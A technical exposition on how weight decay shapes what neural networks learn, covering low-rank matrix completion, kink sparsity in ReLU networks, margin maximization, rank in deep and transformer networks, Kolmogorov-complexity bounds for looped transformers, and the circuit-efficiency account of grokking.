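Suppose a table has two rows and two columns, and its three known entries all equal 1. If the missing entry is 0, the nuclear norm is √5, or about 2.24. If it is 1, both rows are equal, so the rank is one and the nuclear norm is 2, the lowest possible value. Weight decay therefore favors a 1 in the factorized model, which continues the pattern, and a 0 in the model with one parameter per entry.

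Boursier and colleagues ran a larger version of this test on a random 20×20 matrix of rank 3. They trained on half of its entries, using factors that allowed a rank of up to 10, with λ = 0.001. The training loss fell almost to zero by about time 1, but the product then had many large singular values and was wrong on the other half of the entries. From about time 100, all but three of the singular values shrank toward zero, and the remaining three approached the true values. By time 10,000, the model had recovered the whole matrix.

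Their theorem about the slow drift doesn't fully cover this outcome, because it excludes degenerate points, and low-rank matrices can be among them. Sparse solutions of diagonal networks can be too.

Lyu and colleagues proved that, in a related model of symmetric matrices, gradient flow with weight decay converges with high probability to a global minimum of the penalized loss. The proof assumes that the true matrix has a small fixed rank, that its components are spread over many entries, and that the number of known entries is somewhat larger than the number of rows. The error in the recovered matrix shrinks in proportion to √λ.

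Their experiment used a 97×97 multiplication table, which has rank one because every entry is the product of a row number and a column number. The model trained on 5% of the entries. Their theory predicts that, with large initial weights, the early solution fills every missing entry with zero unless its mirror image across the diagonal is known. The model fitted its training entries within about 10 steps, and test loss dropped later, when the model moved to a low-rank solution.

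### ReLU neurons and changes of slope

A two-layer ReLU network adds up the outputs of many neurons, each of which computes

u · ReLU(v·x + b)

where v is a vector of input weights, u is an output weight and b is a bias, a constant added before the ReLU. Multiplying v and b by a positive constant c and dividing u by c leaves the neuron's output unchanged, but it changes the penalty. With u = 8 and v = 2, half the sum of squares is 34. With u = 4 and v = 4 the neuron computes the same function after the matching change to b, and the cost is 16. This is the minimum, since ½(u² + ‖v‖²) is never below |u|·‖v‖ and equals it when the two sizes match. If the penalty leaves out the biases, the cost of the whole network is therefore

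the sum over all neurons of |u|·‖v‖

Once again, a penalty on squares has become a sum of absolute sizes.

With a single input, this sum has a simple geometric meaning. Each neuron contributes a line with one kink, at the point where the ReLU switches on, and |u|·|v| is the change of slope at that kink. Savarese and colleagues proved that the cheapest network for a function f costs

max( ∫|f″(x)| dx , |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)| )

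The integral adds up the sizes of all changes in slope, upward or downward, along the real line. The other term matters for functions that are nearly straight. For a line of slope s the integral is zero, but a ReLU network needs two neurons facing opposite ways to produce the line, and the other term accounts for their weights with a value of 2|s|.

This minimum norm doesn't depend on the number of neurons. A smooth curve needs infinitely many kinks, but its total change of slope can be small. The formula also applies to finite networks, because with N training points at least one minimum-norm solution has at most N + 1 neurons.

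The rescaling argument also works for several inputs, but the smallest weight norm needed to represent a given function is harder to describe. *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (Ongie, Willett and colleagues, 2019) studies which functions of many inputs have a finite norm in this sense. *Banach Space Representer Theorems for Neural Networks and Ridge Splines* (Parhi and Nowak, 2020) expresses a closely related penalty through the Radon transform, which replaces a function by its integrals over lines or planes. It also shows that finite two-layer networks solve the problem of fitting data under this penalty.

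### The cheapest curve through given points

Savarese and colleagues also showed that joining neighboring training points with straight lines gives a function with the smallest norm of any that fits the data. The data fix the average slope between each pair of neighbors, so any function through the points must change slope by at least the differences between these averages, and straight segments change it by no more than that.

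Other functions can have the same norm. Consider the points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3), where the slopes between neighbors are 0, 1 and 2. Joining the points with straight segments gives kinks at x = 1 and x = 2, each of which raises the slope by 1. A single neuron with a kink at x = 1.5 that raises the slope by 2 also passes through all four points. Both functions have a total change of slope of 2, but their values at x = 1.5 are 0.5 and 0. Any weighted average of the two also has a total change of slope of 2, so infinitely many functions have the minimum norm.

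*Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D* (Hanin, 2021) describes all the functions that tie for the smallest norm when the network has an additional linear term that the penalty ignores. They depend on how the slope changes at each interior training point when straight segments join neighboring points. If the slope increases at one point and decreases at the next, every minimum-norm function is straight between them. If it increases at both, the function may follow any upward-bending curve that stays below the segment between them and above the extensions of the neighboring segments. If it decreases at both, the function may follow any downward-bending curve that stays above the segment and below those extensions.

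Hanin's description leads to an error bound. If the true function never changes faster than L units of output per unit of input, and m noiseless training points are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, then every minimum-norm function is within 2L/m of the truth throughout that interval. No method could improve on this by more than a constant factor. With L = 1 and 100 points, the error is at most 0.02. Where data are dense, it therefore matters little which of the tied minimum-norm functions is selected.

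The ties also occur in actual training. Savarese and colleagues fitted ten points with networks of 20 and 100 neurons and a very weak penalty. Both reached the minimum cost but computed different functions.

### Beyond the last data point

Hanin's solutions are all identical outside the range of the data. Each continues the line through the first two training points to the left and the line through the last two to the right. For the four points above, the prediction at x = 10 is 17.

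The data do not determine whether 17 is right. The points also fit the formula x(x − 1)/2, which counts the pairs among x objects and gives 45 at x = 10. Adding more points from this formula between 0 and 3 would bring the fitted curve closer to it there, but the network would still continue in a straight line past 3, while the formula's curve keeps getting steeper.

Without the free linear term, even straight-line continuation can fail. Suppose the only training points are (0, 0) and (1, 1). The formula of Savarese and colleagues gives the straight line through them a norm of 2. A function that is flat up to x = 0 and then rises with slope 1 has a norm of only 1, as does a function that rises with slope 1 up to x = 1 and is flat afterward. At x = 10, the first function equals 10 and the second equals 1. *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (2023) notes that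 the extra term rarely affects the solution, and mainly matters when there are very few points or the slope is extreme.

### What penalizing the biases changes

The results so far leave the biases out of the penalty, whereas weight decay applied to every parameter shrinks them too. Boursier and Flammarion (2023), in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, showed that this apparently minor difference removes the ties. With a free linear term, the cost of a function becomes

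∫√(1 + x²) · |f″(x)| dx

A change of slope now costs more the farther it is from x = 0, because a distant kink needs a large bias. The four-point example shows the effect:

| Function | Value at 1.5 | Value at 10 | Cost without biases | Cost with biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinks at 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 17 | 2 | 3.65 |
| One kink at 1.5 | 0 | 17 | 2 | 3.61 |

The weight √(1 + x²) curves upward, so one kink in the middle adds slightly less to the norm than two kinks on either side of it. Boursier and Flammarion proved that the function with the smallest norm through any set of points is unique and has fewer kinks than there are points. It also has the fewest kinks possible if no six consecutive points all bend the same way. Points on a parabola violate this condition, and Boursier and Flammarion give an example in which the function with the smallest norm does not have the fewest kinks. For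 classification with a single input, the result needs no such condition.

Boursier and Flammarion trained a network of 200 neurons with λ = 0.001. When the penalty included the biases, the final function had two kinks, the fewest that could fit the data. When the penalty left out the biases, the kinks were scattered, and the function bent gradually in one place and had an extra kink in another. Both penalties gave functions with few kinks when training started from small weights, because gradient descent itself then favors small biases. Boursier and Flammarion leave open whether fewer kinks improve predictions.

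Boursier and colleagues trained a network of 100 neurons on ten points between −2 and 2. The true function was a sum of three ReLUs. They used large initial weights and applied weight decay of λ = 0.001 to both weights and biases. By time 1 the network fitted all ten points but matched the true function poorly between them. The norm began to fall around time 1/λ, and by about time 100,000 the network had settled on a function with few kinks that was much closer to the true one. This doesn't show that weight decay suits arbitrary curves, because the true function was itself a small ReLU network.

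### How separate neurons come to share a kink

The network in that experiment still had 100 neurons at the end. A large network can compute a function with few kinks if many of its neurons have their kinks at the same point. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies how this happens in a two-layer ReLU network with one input.

Weight decay shrinks a neuron's input weight and bias by the same factor, which leaves the kink where it is, so decay can't line the neurons up directly. But decay also constantly pulls the network slightly away from an exact fit, so a small error always remains on the training data, and the gradient of the loss from this error moves the kinks. Xu and colleagues show that, for a given error, the gradient can attract the kinks to only finitely many positions. As the neurons shrink, the error grows and the attraction becomes stronger.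 Once the sizes of the neurons have nearly settled, neurons close to the same attracting position converge on it exponentially fast, under assumptions that Xu and colleagues make about the late stage of training.

A network of 200 neurons, trained on four points from a function with two kinks, fitted the data within a few hundred passes through the training set. The sizes of the neurons settled after about 16,000 passes, and by 80,000 the active neurons had gathered into two tight groups. The resulting function was close to the target. With other target functions, the neurons gathered at more positions than the target had kinks, and the theory doesn't guarantee that these positions match the kinks.

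### The largest margin for a given norm

In classification with cross-entropy, the best solution under a very small λ has the largest margin for its norm, as the first section explained. A short calculation makes this concrete for a two-layer ReLU network without an output bias, in which doubling all the parameters quadruples the output. Let γ be the margin that a classifier would have if its parameters were rescaled to a norm of 1. At norm ‖θ‖, its lead on the worst training example is γ‖θ‖². When the leads are large, each example adds about e raised to minus its lead to the loss. Following an approximation that Wei and colleagues give, which counts only the worst example, the total to minimize is

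exp(−γ‖θ‖²) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

To get a lead of 10, a classifier with γ = 0.1 needs a squared norm of 100, while one with γ = 0.2 needs only 50 and pays half the penalty. If each classifier uses its best norm, the total comes to

(λ/2γ) · (1 + log(2γ/λ))

For very small λ, the logarithm is nearly the same for all reasonable values of the margin γ, so the total is almost inversely proportional to γ and is smallest for the classifier with the largest margin. With a larger λ, the leads stay small, so examples other than the worst also contribute to the loss, and the classifier with the smallest total need not have the largest margin.

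The function that weight decay favors again depends on the architecture. In an ordinary linear classifier, weight decay favors the largest margin for a given L2 norm of the weights, which places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training points. In a diagonal network, it favors the largest margin for a given L1 norm, so the classifier tends to use few inputs.

Wei and colleagues constructed a classification task on which preferring large margins provably helps. Each input has d coordinates, but only the first two carry information about its class. In one class the first coordinate is 1 or −1 and the second is 0, and in the other class these are swapped. The remaining coordinates are random. Four ReLU neurons can compute |x₁| − |x₂|, which separates the classes with a large margin at a small norm. With weak decay, the best solution generalizes from a number of examples proportional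 to d. A kernel method, which combines fixed random features as a network does in its kernel regime, needs at least on the order of d² examples because it cannot concentrate on the two useful coordinates. This comparison assumes that training finds the best solution. Wei and colleagues prove that noisy gradient descent does so in a reasonable number of steps, but only for infinitely wide two-layer networks.

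### Grokking and misgrokking in diagonal networks

Lyu and colleagues used diagonal networks to show that the same late change can help or harm. When such a network starts with large, equal values of u and v, its early solution is the ordinary linear classifier with the largest L2 margin. After the transition that the previous section described, theory predicts a move toward the largest L1 margin. (The proof guarantees only a KKT point, although Lyu and colleagues expect that a stronger result is possible.)

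In the first experiment, each input was a list of 100,000 numbers, all 1 or −1, and its class depended on only three of them. The network trained on 256 examples with λ = 0.001. Standard bounds indicate that when k of d numbers matter, a classifier with the largest L2 margin needs on the order of kd examples, which is 300,000 here, and one with the largest L1 margin needs on the order of k²·log d, or about 100. These figures omit constant factors, but 256 is far below the first and above the second. The network fitted its training examples quickly, but its test accuracy stayed poor for a long time before rising abruptly to 100%.

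The second experiment is the misgrokking run from the previous section, in which test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly 50% during long training on 32 examples. The true rule was a random direction in the input space, so almost every input mattered a little. Lyu and colleagues drew random points and pushed the two classes apart along this direction, leaving a gap of 25 between them. This gap gave the true rule a large L2 margin, which is why the early solution matched it.

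The L1 norm explains the drop. In 10,000 dimensions, a weight vector of length 1 has an L1 norm of 100 if it uses all inputs equally, but only 1 if it uses a single input. Weight decay on a diagonal network therefore heavily penalizes a rule that depends on every input. With many inputs and only 32 examples, some small group of inputs will match the labels by chance, and a rule based on that group can have a larger margin relative to its L1 norm than the rule that uses every input.

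In the two-weight example from the start of this section, a diagonal network that starts with very large, equal parameters first reaches (0.8, 0.4), the solution with the smallest L2 norm, and later moves to (1, 0). This later move changes the prediction for the input (0, 1) from 0.4 to 0. The change corrects the prediction if the true rule is y = x₁, but makes a correct prediction wrong if the true rule is y = 0.8x₁ + 0.4x₂.

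### When the preference helps

Preferring a small norm helps when the architecture can represent the true rule with a small norm compared with the other functions that fit the data. Sparse rules have a small norm in a diagonal network, as do low-rank tables in a factorized model and functions with few changes of slope in a ReLU network. If the true rule requires a large norm, weight decay can select a function with a smaller norm that agrees with the rule only on the training data. More data reduce this risk by ruling out such functions, but only for the kinds of input that the data cover.

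A rule's norm can also depend on the coordinates used for its inputs. Suppose the true rule is y = x₁, but we record each input as a = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and b = (x₁ − x₂)/√2. This rotates the axes and loses no information. In the new coordinates, the true rule has weights of 0.71 on both a and b, so its L1 norm is 1.41 instead of 1. The training example (2, 1) now has a much larger value of a than of b, and the diagonal network's solution with the smallest norm puts a weight of 0.94 on a and none on b. For the original input (0, 1), it predicts 0.67, whereas the same architecture correctly predicted 0 before the rotation. The ordinary linear model predicts 0.4 in both cases, because rotating the axes does not change the L2 norm.

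## Low rank, small circuits and short programs in deep networks

The factorized model of the previous section multiplies two matrices, and weight decay on both favors products with a small nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. A deep linear network extends this to more layers. It multiplies its input by L matrices in turn, so its function is still a single matrix:

A = W_L · … · W₂ · W₁

The cheapest way to produce a component of strength σ is to give every layer an equal factor of σ^(1/L). Each factor adds σ^(2/L) to the squared parameter norm, and there are L of them. The smallest squared norm at which the network can compute A is therefore

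R(A; L) = L · (σ₁^(2/L) + σ₂^(2/L) + …)

Wang and Jacot (2023) start from this formula in *Implicit bias of SGD in L₂-regularized linear DNNs* and credit it to Dai, Karzand and Srebro. It leaves out the factor ½ used earlier. The table applies the formula to a rank-one matrix with singular values (2, 0) and a rank-two matrix with singular values (1, 1).

| Layers L | Squared norm for (2, 0) | Squared norm for (1, 1) |
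|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4.76 | 6 |
| 4 | 5.66 | 8 |
| 10 | 11.49 | 20 |

One layer favors rank two, two layers give a tie, and every further layer increases the advantage of rank one.

This can change predictions. The 2×2 matrix filled with ones and the identity matrix both have ones on the diagonal, but their singular values are (2, 0) and (1, 1). Suppose the training data fix only the two diagonal entries, at 1. In a one-layer network, the minimum-norm solution sets the other two entries to 0. In a four-layer network, it sets both to 1 or both to −1. The two four-layer solutions have the same norm, so weight decay doesn't determine the sign.

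For large L, *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features* (2023) approximates the formula by

R(A; L) ≈ L · rank(A) + 2 · log(product of the nonzero singular values)

In a very deep network, weight decay therefore favors matrices of the lowest rank and, among those, the one with the smallest product of nonzero singular values.

With more than two layers, the average of two functions can have a higher representation cost than either function. At L = 4, the diagonal matrices with entries (2, 0) and (0, 2) each have a cost of 5.66, but their average, the identity, has a cost of 8. Ongie and Parhi (2026), in *Representation Costs in Data Science*, prove that this also happens in ReLU networks with more than two layers and at least two inputs and two outputs. Deep nonlinear networks have no explicit formula like the one above. *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (2022) instead proposes a notion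 of rank for nonlinear functions.

### When the lowest rank has the larger norm

Low rank and low norm don't always go together, and a small matrix-completion task that Wang and Jacot used shows why. The matrix has ones on its diagonal and a small number ε in the bottom left corner, and the top right entry is missing. Only the value 1/ε gives the matrix rank one. With ε = 0.25, that value is 4. The formula gives these squared norms for 4 and for a much smaller value, 0.25:

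| Layers L | Missing entry 4 (rank one) | Missing entry 0.25 (rank two) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.50 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 7.87 | 5.96 |
| 4 | 8.25 | 7.94 |
| 5 | 8.92 | 9.92 |

The rank-one matrix needs a large entry, and with fewer than five layers this costs more than the lower rank saves.

Wang and Jacot treat rank one as the right answer. The penalized loss of a linear network with more than two layers has several local minima of different ranks, and for small ε, plain gradient descent almost always ended at a rank-two minimum. Stochastic gradient descent could escape it. A three-layer network trained with ε = 0.25, λ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.2 jumped to rank one after about 2,000 steps. They also copied the network at various times and continued training with λ = 0.001, so that the copies could fit the data closely. Only the copies made after the jump filled in the missing entry correctly.

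Wang and Jacot prove that, for small enough λ and learning rate, such jumps only lower the rank. If random sampling draws entries from only a few columns of the matrix for a long time, decay shrinks the other columns almost to zero. Once a singular value is small enough, the gradient of the loss along it is too weak to overcome the decay. The wait for a jump can be extremely long, as they acknowledge, and training that never stops eventually reduces the rank to one or zero even if the true matrix has a higher rank.

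In the three-layer experiment, the network ended at a solution with a larger norm than the rank-two alternative. Low rank in a trained network is therefore not by itself evidence that training found a minimum-norm solution.

### Rank in trained vision and language networks

Weight decay can also lower the rank regardless of the loss. *SGD and Weight Decay Secretly Minimize the Rank of Your Neural Network* (2022) derives a bound on rank from the update rule alone. Each step adds a matrix whose rank is limited by the batch size, and decay shrinks the contributions of old steps, so the weights are approximately a sum of recent updates. The bound is proportional to the batch size divided by the product of learning rate and decay. It can be very loose. With a learning rate of 0.1, a decay of 0.0005 and a tolerance of 1%, the bound is at least 53,000 even for batches of one example. No weight matrix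 in ResNet-18, the image classifier used in the experiments, can have a rank above 512.

Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, trained an image classifier with weight decay coefficients from 0 to 0.1, and an image generator, a speech recognizer and a small transformer language model with coefficients from 0 to 10. Yunis measured the effective rank of each weight matrix, which is the entropy of its singular values after scaling them to add up to 1. It is zero if only one singular value is nonzero and highest if all are equal. Stronger decay lowered the effective rank in all four networks, and at the top of the range the weights collapsed toward zero. Moderate decay could improve performance over no decay, but the networks failed when the rank became too low.

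The data also affect the rank. Yunis trained networks on images with either true or random labels, and found that the inner layers had much lower rank with true labels. Part of the low rank in a trained network may therefore reflect structure in the task.

The clearest prediction for large language models is that weight decay lowers the rank of the matrix products in attention, the part of a transformer that determines how much each word draws on every other. The product of a query matrix and a key matrix helps determine the attention scores, and the product of a value matrix and a projection matrix determines what information passes between positions. Because each product has two factors, decay on the factors acts as a nuclear-norm penalty on the product. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (2024) found that stronger decay lowered the rank of both products in language models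 and in an image transformer trained on ImageNet.

In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement on language models of up to 4 billion parameters. They measured rank as the fraction of singular values, starting from the largest, needed to reach 95% of their sum. At the usual decay of 0.1, the query-key and value-projection products both had nearly full rank. In an OLMo-2 model with about 1.5 billion parameters, a decay of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the query-key product but left the value-projection product close to full rank. In Llama-2 models, the value-projection rank was stable up to a decay of 1.0. Above that, it collapsed and performance dropped significantly.

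Halving the rank did not visibly harm the models. Among those trained on 20 tokens (pieces of text) per parameter, models with a weight decay of 1.0 performed best after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. Han and colleagues suggest that a lower rank keeps a model from fitting noise in its pretraining data, but they did not test this by changing the rank independently of the decay. At the default setting, the nuclear-norm effect is too weak to make attention markedly low-rank.

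### Small circuits

Rank is a crude measure of the simplicity of a nonlinear network's computation, because a network of full rank may carry out a simple sequence of operations. In *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, Jacot (2025) instead measures simplicity by the number of operations. A binary circuit combines input bits through AND, OR and NOT gates. A function's circuit size, for a permitted error ε, is the number of gates in the smallest circuit that approximates the function within ε. Jacot compares this number with a measure of the parameters of a ResNet, a network in which each layer adds its output to its input.

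The measure isn't the L2 norm. It is close to

the sum over all parameters of |θᵢ| · (how strongly the output responds to a change in θᵢ)

The measure R(θ) that appears in the theorem is more complicated, since it also has to limit how errors grow from layer to layer.

Jacot proves bounds in both directions. To turn a network into a circuit, Jacot prunes its connections at random, keeping the more important ones with higher probability, and scales up the remaining weights to compensate. About R(θ)²/ε² connections are enough for an error of ε, however large the original network was, and a circuit of about that size can carry out the pruned computation. To turn a circuit into a network, Jacot replaces AND with the minimum of two numbers, OR with the maximum, and NOT with a change of sign. The network applies the circuit at points on a grid, interpolates between them, and sums several such circuits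 to increase accuracy. The resulting R(θ) grows roughly in proportion to the number of gates, with an additional increase for circuits that need many layers.

The two bounds leave a gap, so translating a circuit into a ResNet and back can square the number of gates. If the smallest adequate circuit has 1,000 gates, minimizing R(θ) guarantees only a circuit of about a million gates, ignoring constants. Jacot suspects that the gap is this large only when the best circuit's intermediate steps are highly irregular, and shows that it is much smaller for chains of smooth functions.

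A network with a small R(θ) must compute a function that is smooth as well as simple. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold needs only a tiny circuit, but no ResNet with finite R(θ) can match the jump at every point. A smoother rule can therefore have a smaller R(θ) than a simple rule with a sharp threshold.

The result supports weight decay only by analogy, because decay penalizes the square of every parameter equally, whereas R(θ) sums absolute values, each weighted by the parameter's influence. Jacot switched to this measure because the L2 norm behaves badly when one combines deep networks. Jacot presents the result as an explanation of what ResNet training does, but leaves proving that gradient descent finds the minimizer of such a measure to future work.

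### Short programs

The Kolmogorov complexity K(f) of a function f is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f on a fixed universal computer, one that can run any program. Printing "01" a million times takes only a few instructions, but a typical random string needs a program about as long as the string itself. No algorithm can compute K in general. A function with a short program can still lack a small circuit if the program runs for a long time, because a program can reuse the same instruction while a circuit needs new gates for every repetition.

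Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, relates K to the norm of a looped transformer. This network applies the same block of layers again and again, gains one position of working memory at each step, and decides for itself when to stop. Its weights have constant precision, which means that each is a multiple of a fixed number δ and no larger than a fixed maximum. For any p of at least 1, the smallest norm at which such a network computes f satisfies

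min ‖θ‖ₚᵖ / δᵖ ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f)

Here ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) goes to infinity, and ‖θ‖ₚᵖ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, each raised to the power p. When p = 2, this sum is the squared parameter norm that weight decay penalizes.

The left side is at least the number of nonzero weights, because every nonzero weight has size at least δ and so contributes at least 1. It equals that number if all the nonzero weights are ±δ. The logarithm arises because a weight's value can hold only a fixed number of bits, while its position in a large network can hold many more.

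One half of the proof turns a network into a program. Suppose the left side equals N for some network. Neurons with no nonzero incoming weight do nothing useful, and removing them leaves at most about N neurons, so identifying the source of a connection takes about log₂ N bits. Listing all the connections takes N log₂ N bits, and the remaining details, including the weight values, take a number of bits proportional to N. Adding a fixed program that simulates transformers gives a complete program for f. This program can't be shorter than K(f), so N can't be much smaller than K(f)/log₂ K(f).

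The other half stores a program in a network, using a large square matrix whose entries are 0 or δ. Each program of n bits can have its own arrangement of the nonzero entries if there are at least 2ⁿ arrangements. Musat shows that about n/log₂ n nonzero entries are enough when n is large. A small additional circuit reads the matrix one entry at a time, and a fixed part of the network then runs the stored program by simulating a universal computer. These additions become negligible as n grows.

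### Limits of the equivalence

The convergence is slow. For a program of a million bits, n/log₂ n is about 50,000, but Musat's formula for the construction gives about 375,000 nonzero entries, more than seven times as many. At a trillion bits, the construction still needs about twice n/log₂ n. A different construction might need fewer entries at practical sizes, but the theorem gives no guarantee for any particular function.

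Musat's result is also about global minima. Musat does not analyze training, and gradient descent may stop at a solution whose norm is far from the smallest. Even the minimizer of the penalized loss compresses the data well only for a suitable λ. With the loss measured in bits, λ must be about (log₂ C)/δᵖ, where C is the length of the shortest combined description of the function and the data given that function. If C is a million bits, the penalty must add about 20 bits for each weight of size δ. The minimizer then gives a description whose length is close to C in relative terms, but its function can differ from the one that achieves C.

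The network must be Turing-universal, meaning it can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. A standard transformer isn't universal if it produces its answer in a single pass through a fixed number of layers, but it becomes universal if it can write out intermediate steps with no limit on length. Musat expects the equivalence to hold for most universal looped networks with constant precision.

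Constant precision also hides a difference between the L1 and L2 norms. In a linear model, the L2 norm favors spreading the weight over many inputs and the L1 norm does not, but the theorem has the same form for p = 1 and p = 2. With a fixed δ, every nonzero weight has magnitude at least δ, so spreading the weight soon stops reducing the L2 norm, and the number of nonzero weights largely determines both norms.

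Finally, the equivalence does not carry over to random draws of weights, such as draws from the Gaussian prior of the first section. It therefore does not show that randomly drawn networks usually compute simple functions, as they would under Solomonoff's universal prior, which makes a function's probability fall exponentially with K. Musat considers ever larger looped networks whose weights are drawn independently from one distribution. If the expected number of nonzero weights grows without limit, the probability of drawing a network with a small norm goes to zero. If that number approaches a finite limit, almost every network drawn produces no output. Musat leaves open whether the first kind of prior could still favor simple functions in some other way, and cites work by Mingard and colleagues with more positive findings for networks without loops.

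### What the norm implies for unseen inputs

The connection gives a bound on held-out error. Musat shows that if a looped network fits n training examples exactly and halts on every input, then with high probability its error rate on new examples from the same distribution is at most about N log₂ N/n, plus smaller terms. With N = 1,000 and n = 1,000,000, the leading term is about 1%. The bound does not cover out-of-distribution inputs.

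What a network does on such inputs nevertheless affects its norm. Ongie and Parhi write the training problem as a loss that depends only on the function's values at the training inputs, plus a penalty that depends on the whole function. Suppose a network learns addition modulo 97 from examples in which the first number is always below 50. One program adds every pair. Another adds when the first number is below 50 and otherwise looks up its answer in a table of arbitrary numbers. Both fit the data, but the second needs the table, a test and an extra branch. If the table is large enough, the second program also has a higher minimum norm. Minimizing the norm thus works against arbitrary behavior off the training data, even though no training example reveals it, and would do so just as much if the table were correct.

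The comparison becomes uncertain when both candidates are simple, because K depends on the chosen universal computer. Changing the computer alters K by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the two computers, but that constant can exceed the difference in K between two functions. If their shortest programs are 400 and 420 bits long on one computer and the translator is 1,000 bits long, the order may reverse on another computer. Musat notes that on finite data one could choose a programming language to fit any notion of simplicity.

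The theorem doesn't settle such cases for complex functions either. If K is 1,000,000 for one function and 1,010,000 for another, the predicted norms are about 50,200 and 50,600. A 1% deviation from the limit could reverse their order, and the theorem allows much larger deviations at any finite size. Arguments that simplicity favors some goals over others, which a later section examines, have the same problem. In practice, which of two short rules a network learns depends on the architecture, as it did for addition and doubling in the previous section.

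## Grokking: why a generalizing circuit replaces a memorizing one

Modular addition offers an easier comparison than the one between two short rules. A network can either compute the sum or store its training examples, and researchers can measure how much parameter norm each method needs. They first had to find out how a grokked network computes the sum. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, by Nanda, Chan and colleagues, explains how a one-layer transformer does this for addition modulo 113. The transformer was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, with λ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.001. It soon fitted these pairs, but its test accuracy approached 100% only after about 10,000 steps.

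### A circuit that adds by rotation

The circuit places the numbers 0 to 112 around a circle, so that adding b means turning by an angle proportional to b. A full turn leads back to the start, which takes care of the wrap-around at 113. Choose a whole number k, the frequency, and let ω = 2πk/113. The computation has three steps:

1. The embedding, a table that turns each input symbol into a vector, represents a by cos(ωa) and sin(ωa), and b by cos(ωb) and sin(ωb).
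2. The attention layer and the neurons after it combine these values into the cosine and sine of ω(a + b). They use the identities cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa)cos(ωb) − sin(ωa)sin(ωb) and sin(ω(a + b)) = sin(ωa)cos(ωb) + cos(ωa)sin(ωb).
3. The output layer gives each candidate answer c the score cos(ω(a + b − c)), which is a weighted sum of the two values from step 2, with weights cos(ωc) and sin(ωc).

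The score reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer. With a single frequency, the highest-scoring wrong answer gets cos(2π/113), or 0.998, which is only slightly less. The network used five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up their scores. The five waves all peak at the right answer and mostly cancel elsewhere. If they have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer, which is off by 16, scores about 2.6.

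Nanda and colleagues checked this description by changing parts of the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss sharply, and removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. Of the network's 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula in a single frequency, and replacing them with that formula did not change the accuracy.

The same method shows when the circuit formed. Until about step 1,400, the network fitted its training data without the five frequencies. From then until step 9,400, removing them harmed the training fit more and more, although test accuracy stayed low. Between steps 9,400 and 14,000, the memorizing parts of the network faded and test performance improved abruptly. The general rule was largely in place thousands of steps before test results improved. The sum of squared weights fell during the second period and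 faster during the third. This timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that weight decay drove both the circuit's formation and the fading of memorization.

### Why waves give a large margin

A network could compute the same table in many other ways. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, proved that in a simplified network, only neurons of this wave-like kind give the largest margin for a given norm, which is what very weak decay favors under cross-entropy. Each neuron in their single hidden layer has a weight u for every first number, a weight v for every second number and a weight z for every answer. For the input (a, b), it adds

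(u_a + v_b)² · z_c

to the score of answer c. Expanding the square gives the product 2·u_a·v_b, the only part that depends on both numbers together.

Any list of weights can be written as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Morwani and colleagues showed that how much a neuron adds, on average, to the right answer's lead depends on the product of the strengths of u, v and z at each frequency, summed over all frequencies. Limiting the norm limits the sum of the squares of these strengths. If all three lists use one frequency at strength 1, with matching phases, the product is 1. If they split the same norm evenly between two frequencies, each strength falls to 0.71 and each product to 0.35, so the total is 0.71. A neuron therefore produces the largest lead for its norm when it uses a single frequency.

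This argument concerns the average lead over all pairs, but the margin is the lead on the worst pair. For a prime modulus p, Morwani and colleagues construct a network of 4(p − 1) single-frequency neurons in which every pair has the same lead over every wrong answer. A network's worst lead cannot exceed its average lead, so no network has a larger margin. They also prove that every network with this margin consists of single-frequency neurons.

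The theorem does not describe the transformer exactly. It measures the network's size by the cubes of its neurons' norms instead of their squares, and under that measure the best network uses all (p − 1)/2 frequencies. For addition modulo 113 that is 56 frequencies, whereas the transformer used five. But when Morwani and colleagues trained ReLU networks with the ordinary L2 penalty, most neurons had about 90% of the power of their input weights in one frequency.

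A bigger limitation is that the theorem assumes training on the whole table. It helps explain why a network that adds would use waves, but not why a network trained on 30% of the table would learn to add.

### Circuit efficiency

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposes an explanation for the switch. It distinguishes memorizing circuits, which give the right answers only on the training data, from generalizing circuits, which also give them on the test data. Once a circuit fits the training data, cross-entropy pushes its scores up and weight decay shrinks its parameters. A circuit is more efficient if it produces a given score with a smaller parameter norm. A more efficient circuit needs less additional norm for the same increase in score, so its scores are higher when the two effects balance.

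To explain the delay, the theory also assumes that the network learns the generalizing circuit more slowly than the memorizing one, so memorization brings the training loss close to zero first. The generalizing circuit keeps growing, and it produces the same scores with a smaller weight norm. Training can therefore reduce the sum of the loss and the penalty by strengthening this circuit and weakening the memorizing one. Test accuracy rises once the generalizing circuit's correct scores exceed the memorizing circuit's wrong ones.

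Varma and colleagues tested this reasoning in a simulation where gradient descent adjusted the strengths of two fixed lookup tables. Both tables were right on the training data. On the test data, the general table was also right, but the other was confidently wrong. Each strength was the product of two numbers, so it grew slowly if both numbers started near zero. Test loss fell after a long delay when the general table needed half the norm of the other and started slowly. It never fell when the general table needed twice the norm, and it fell without delay when both tables learned at the same speed. The simulation shows that these assumptions are enough to produce grokking, but not that real networks satisfy them.

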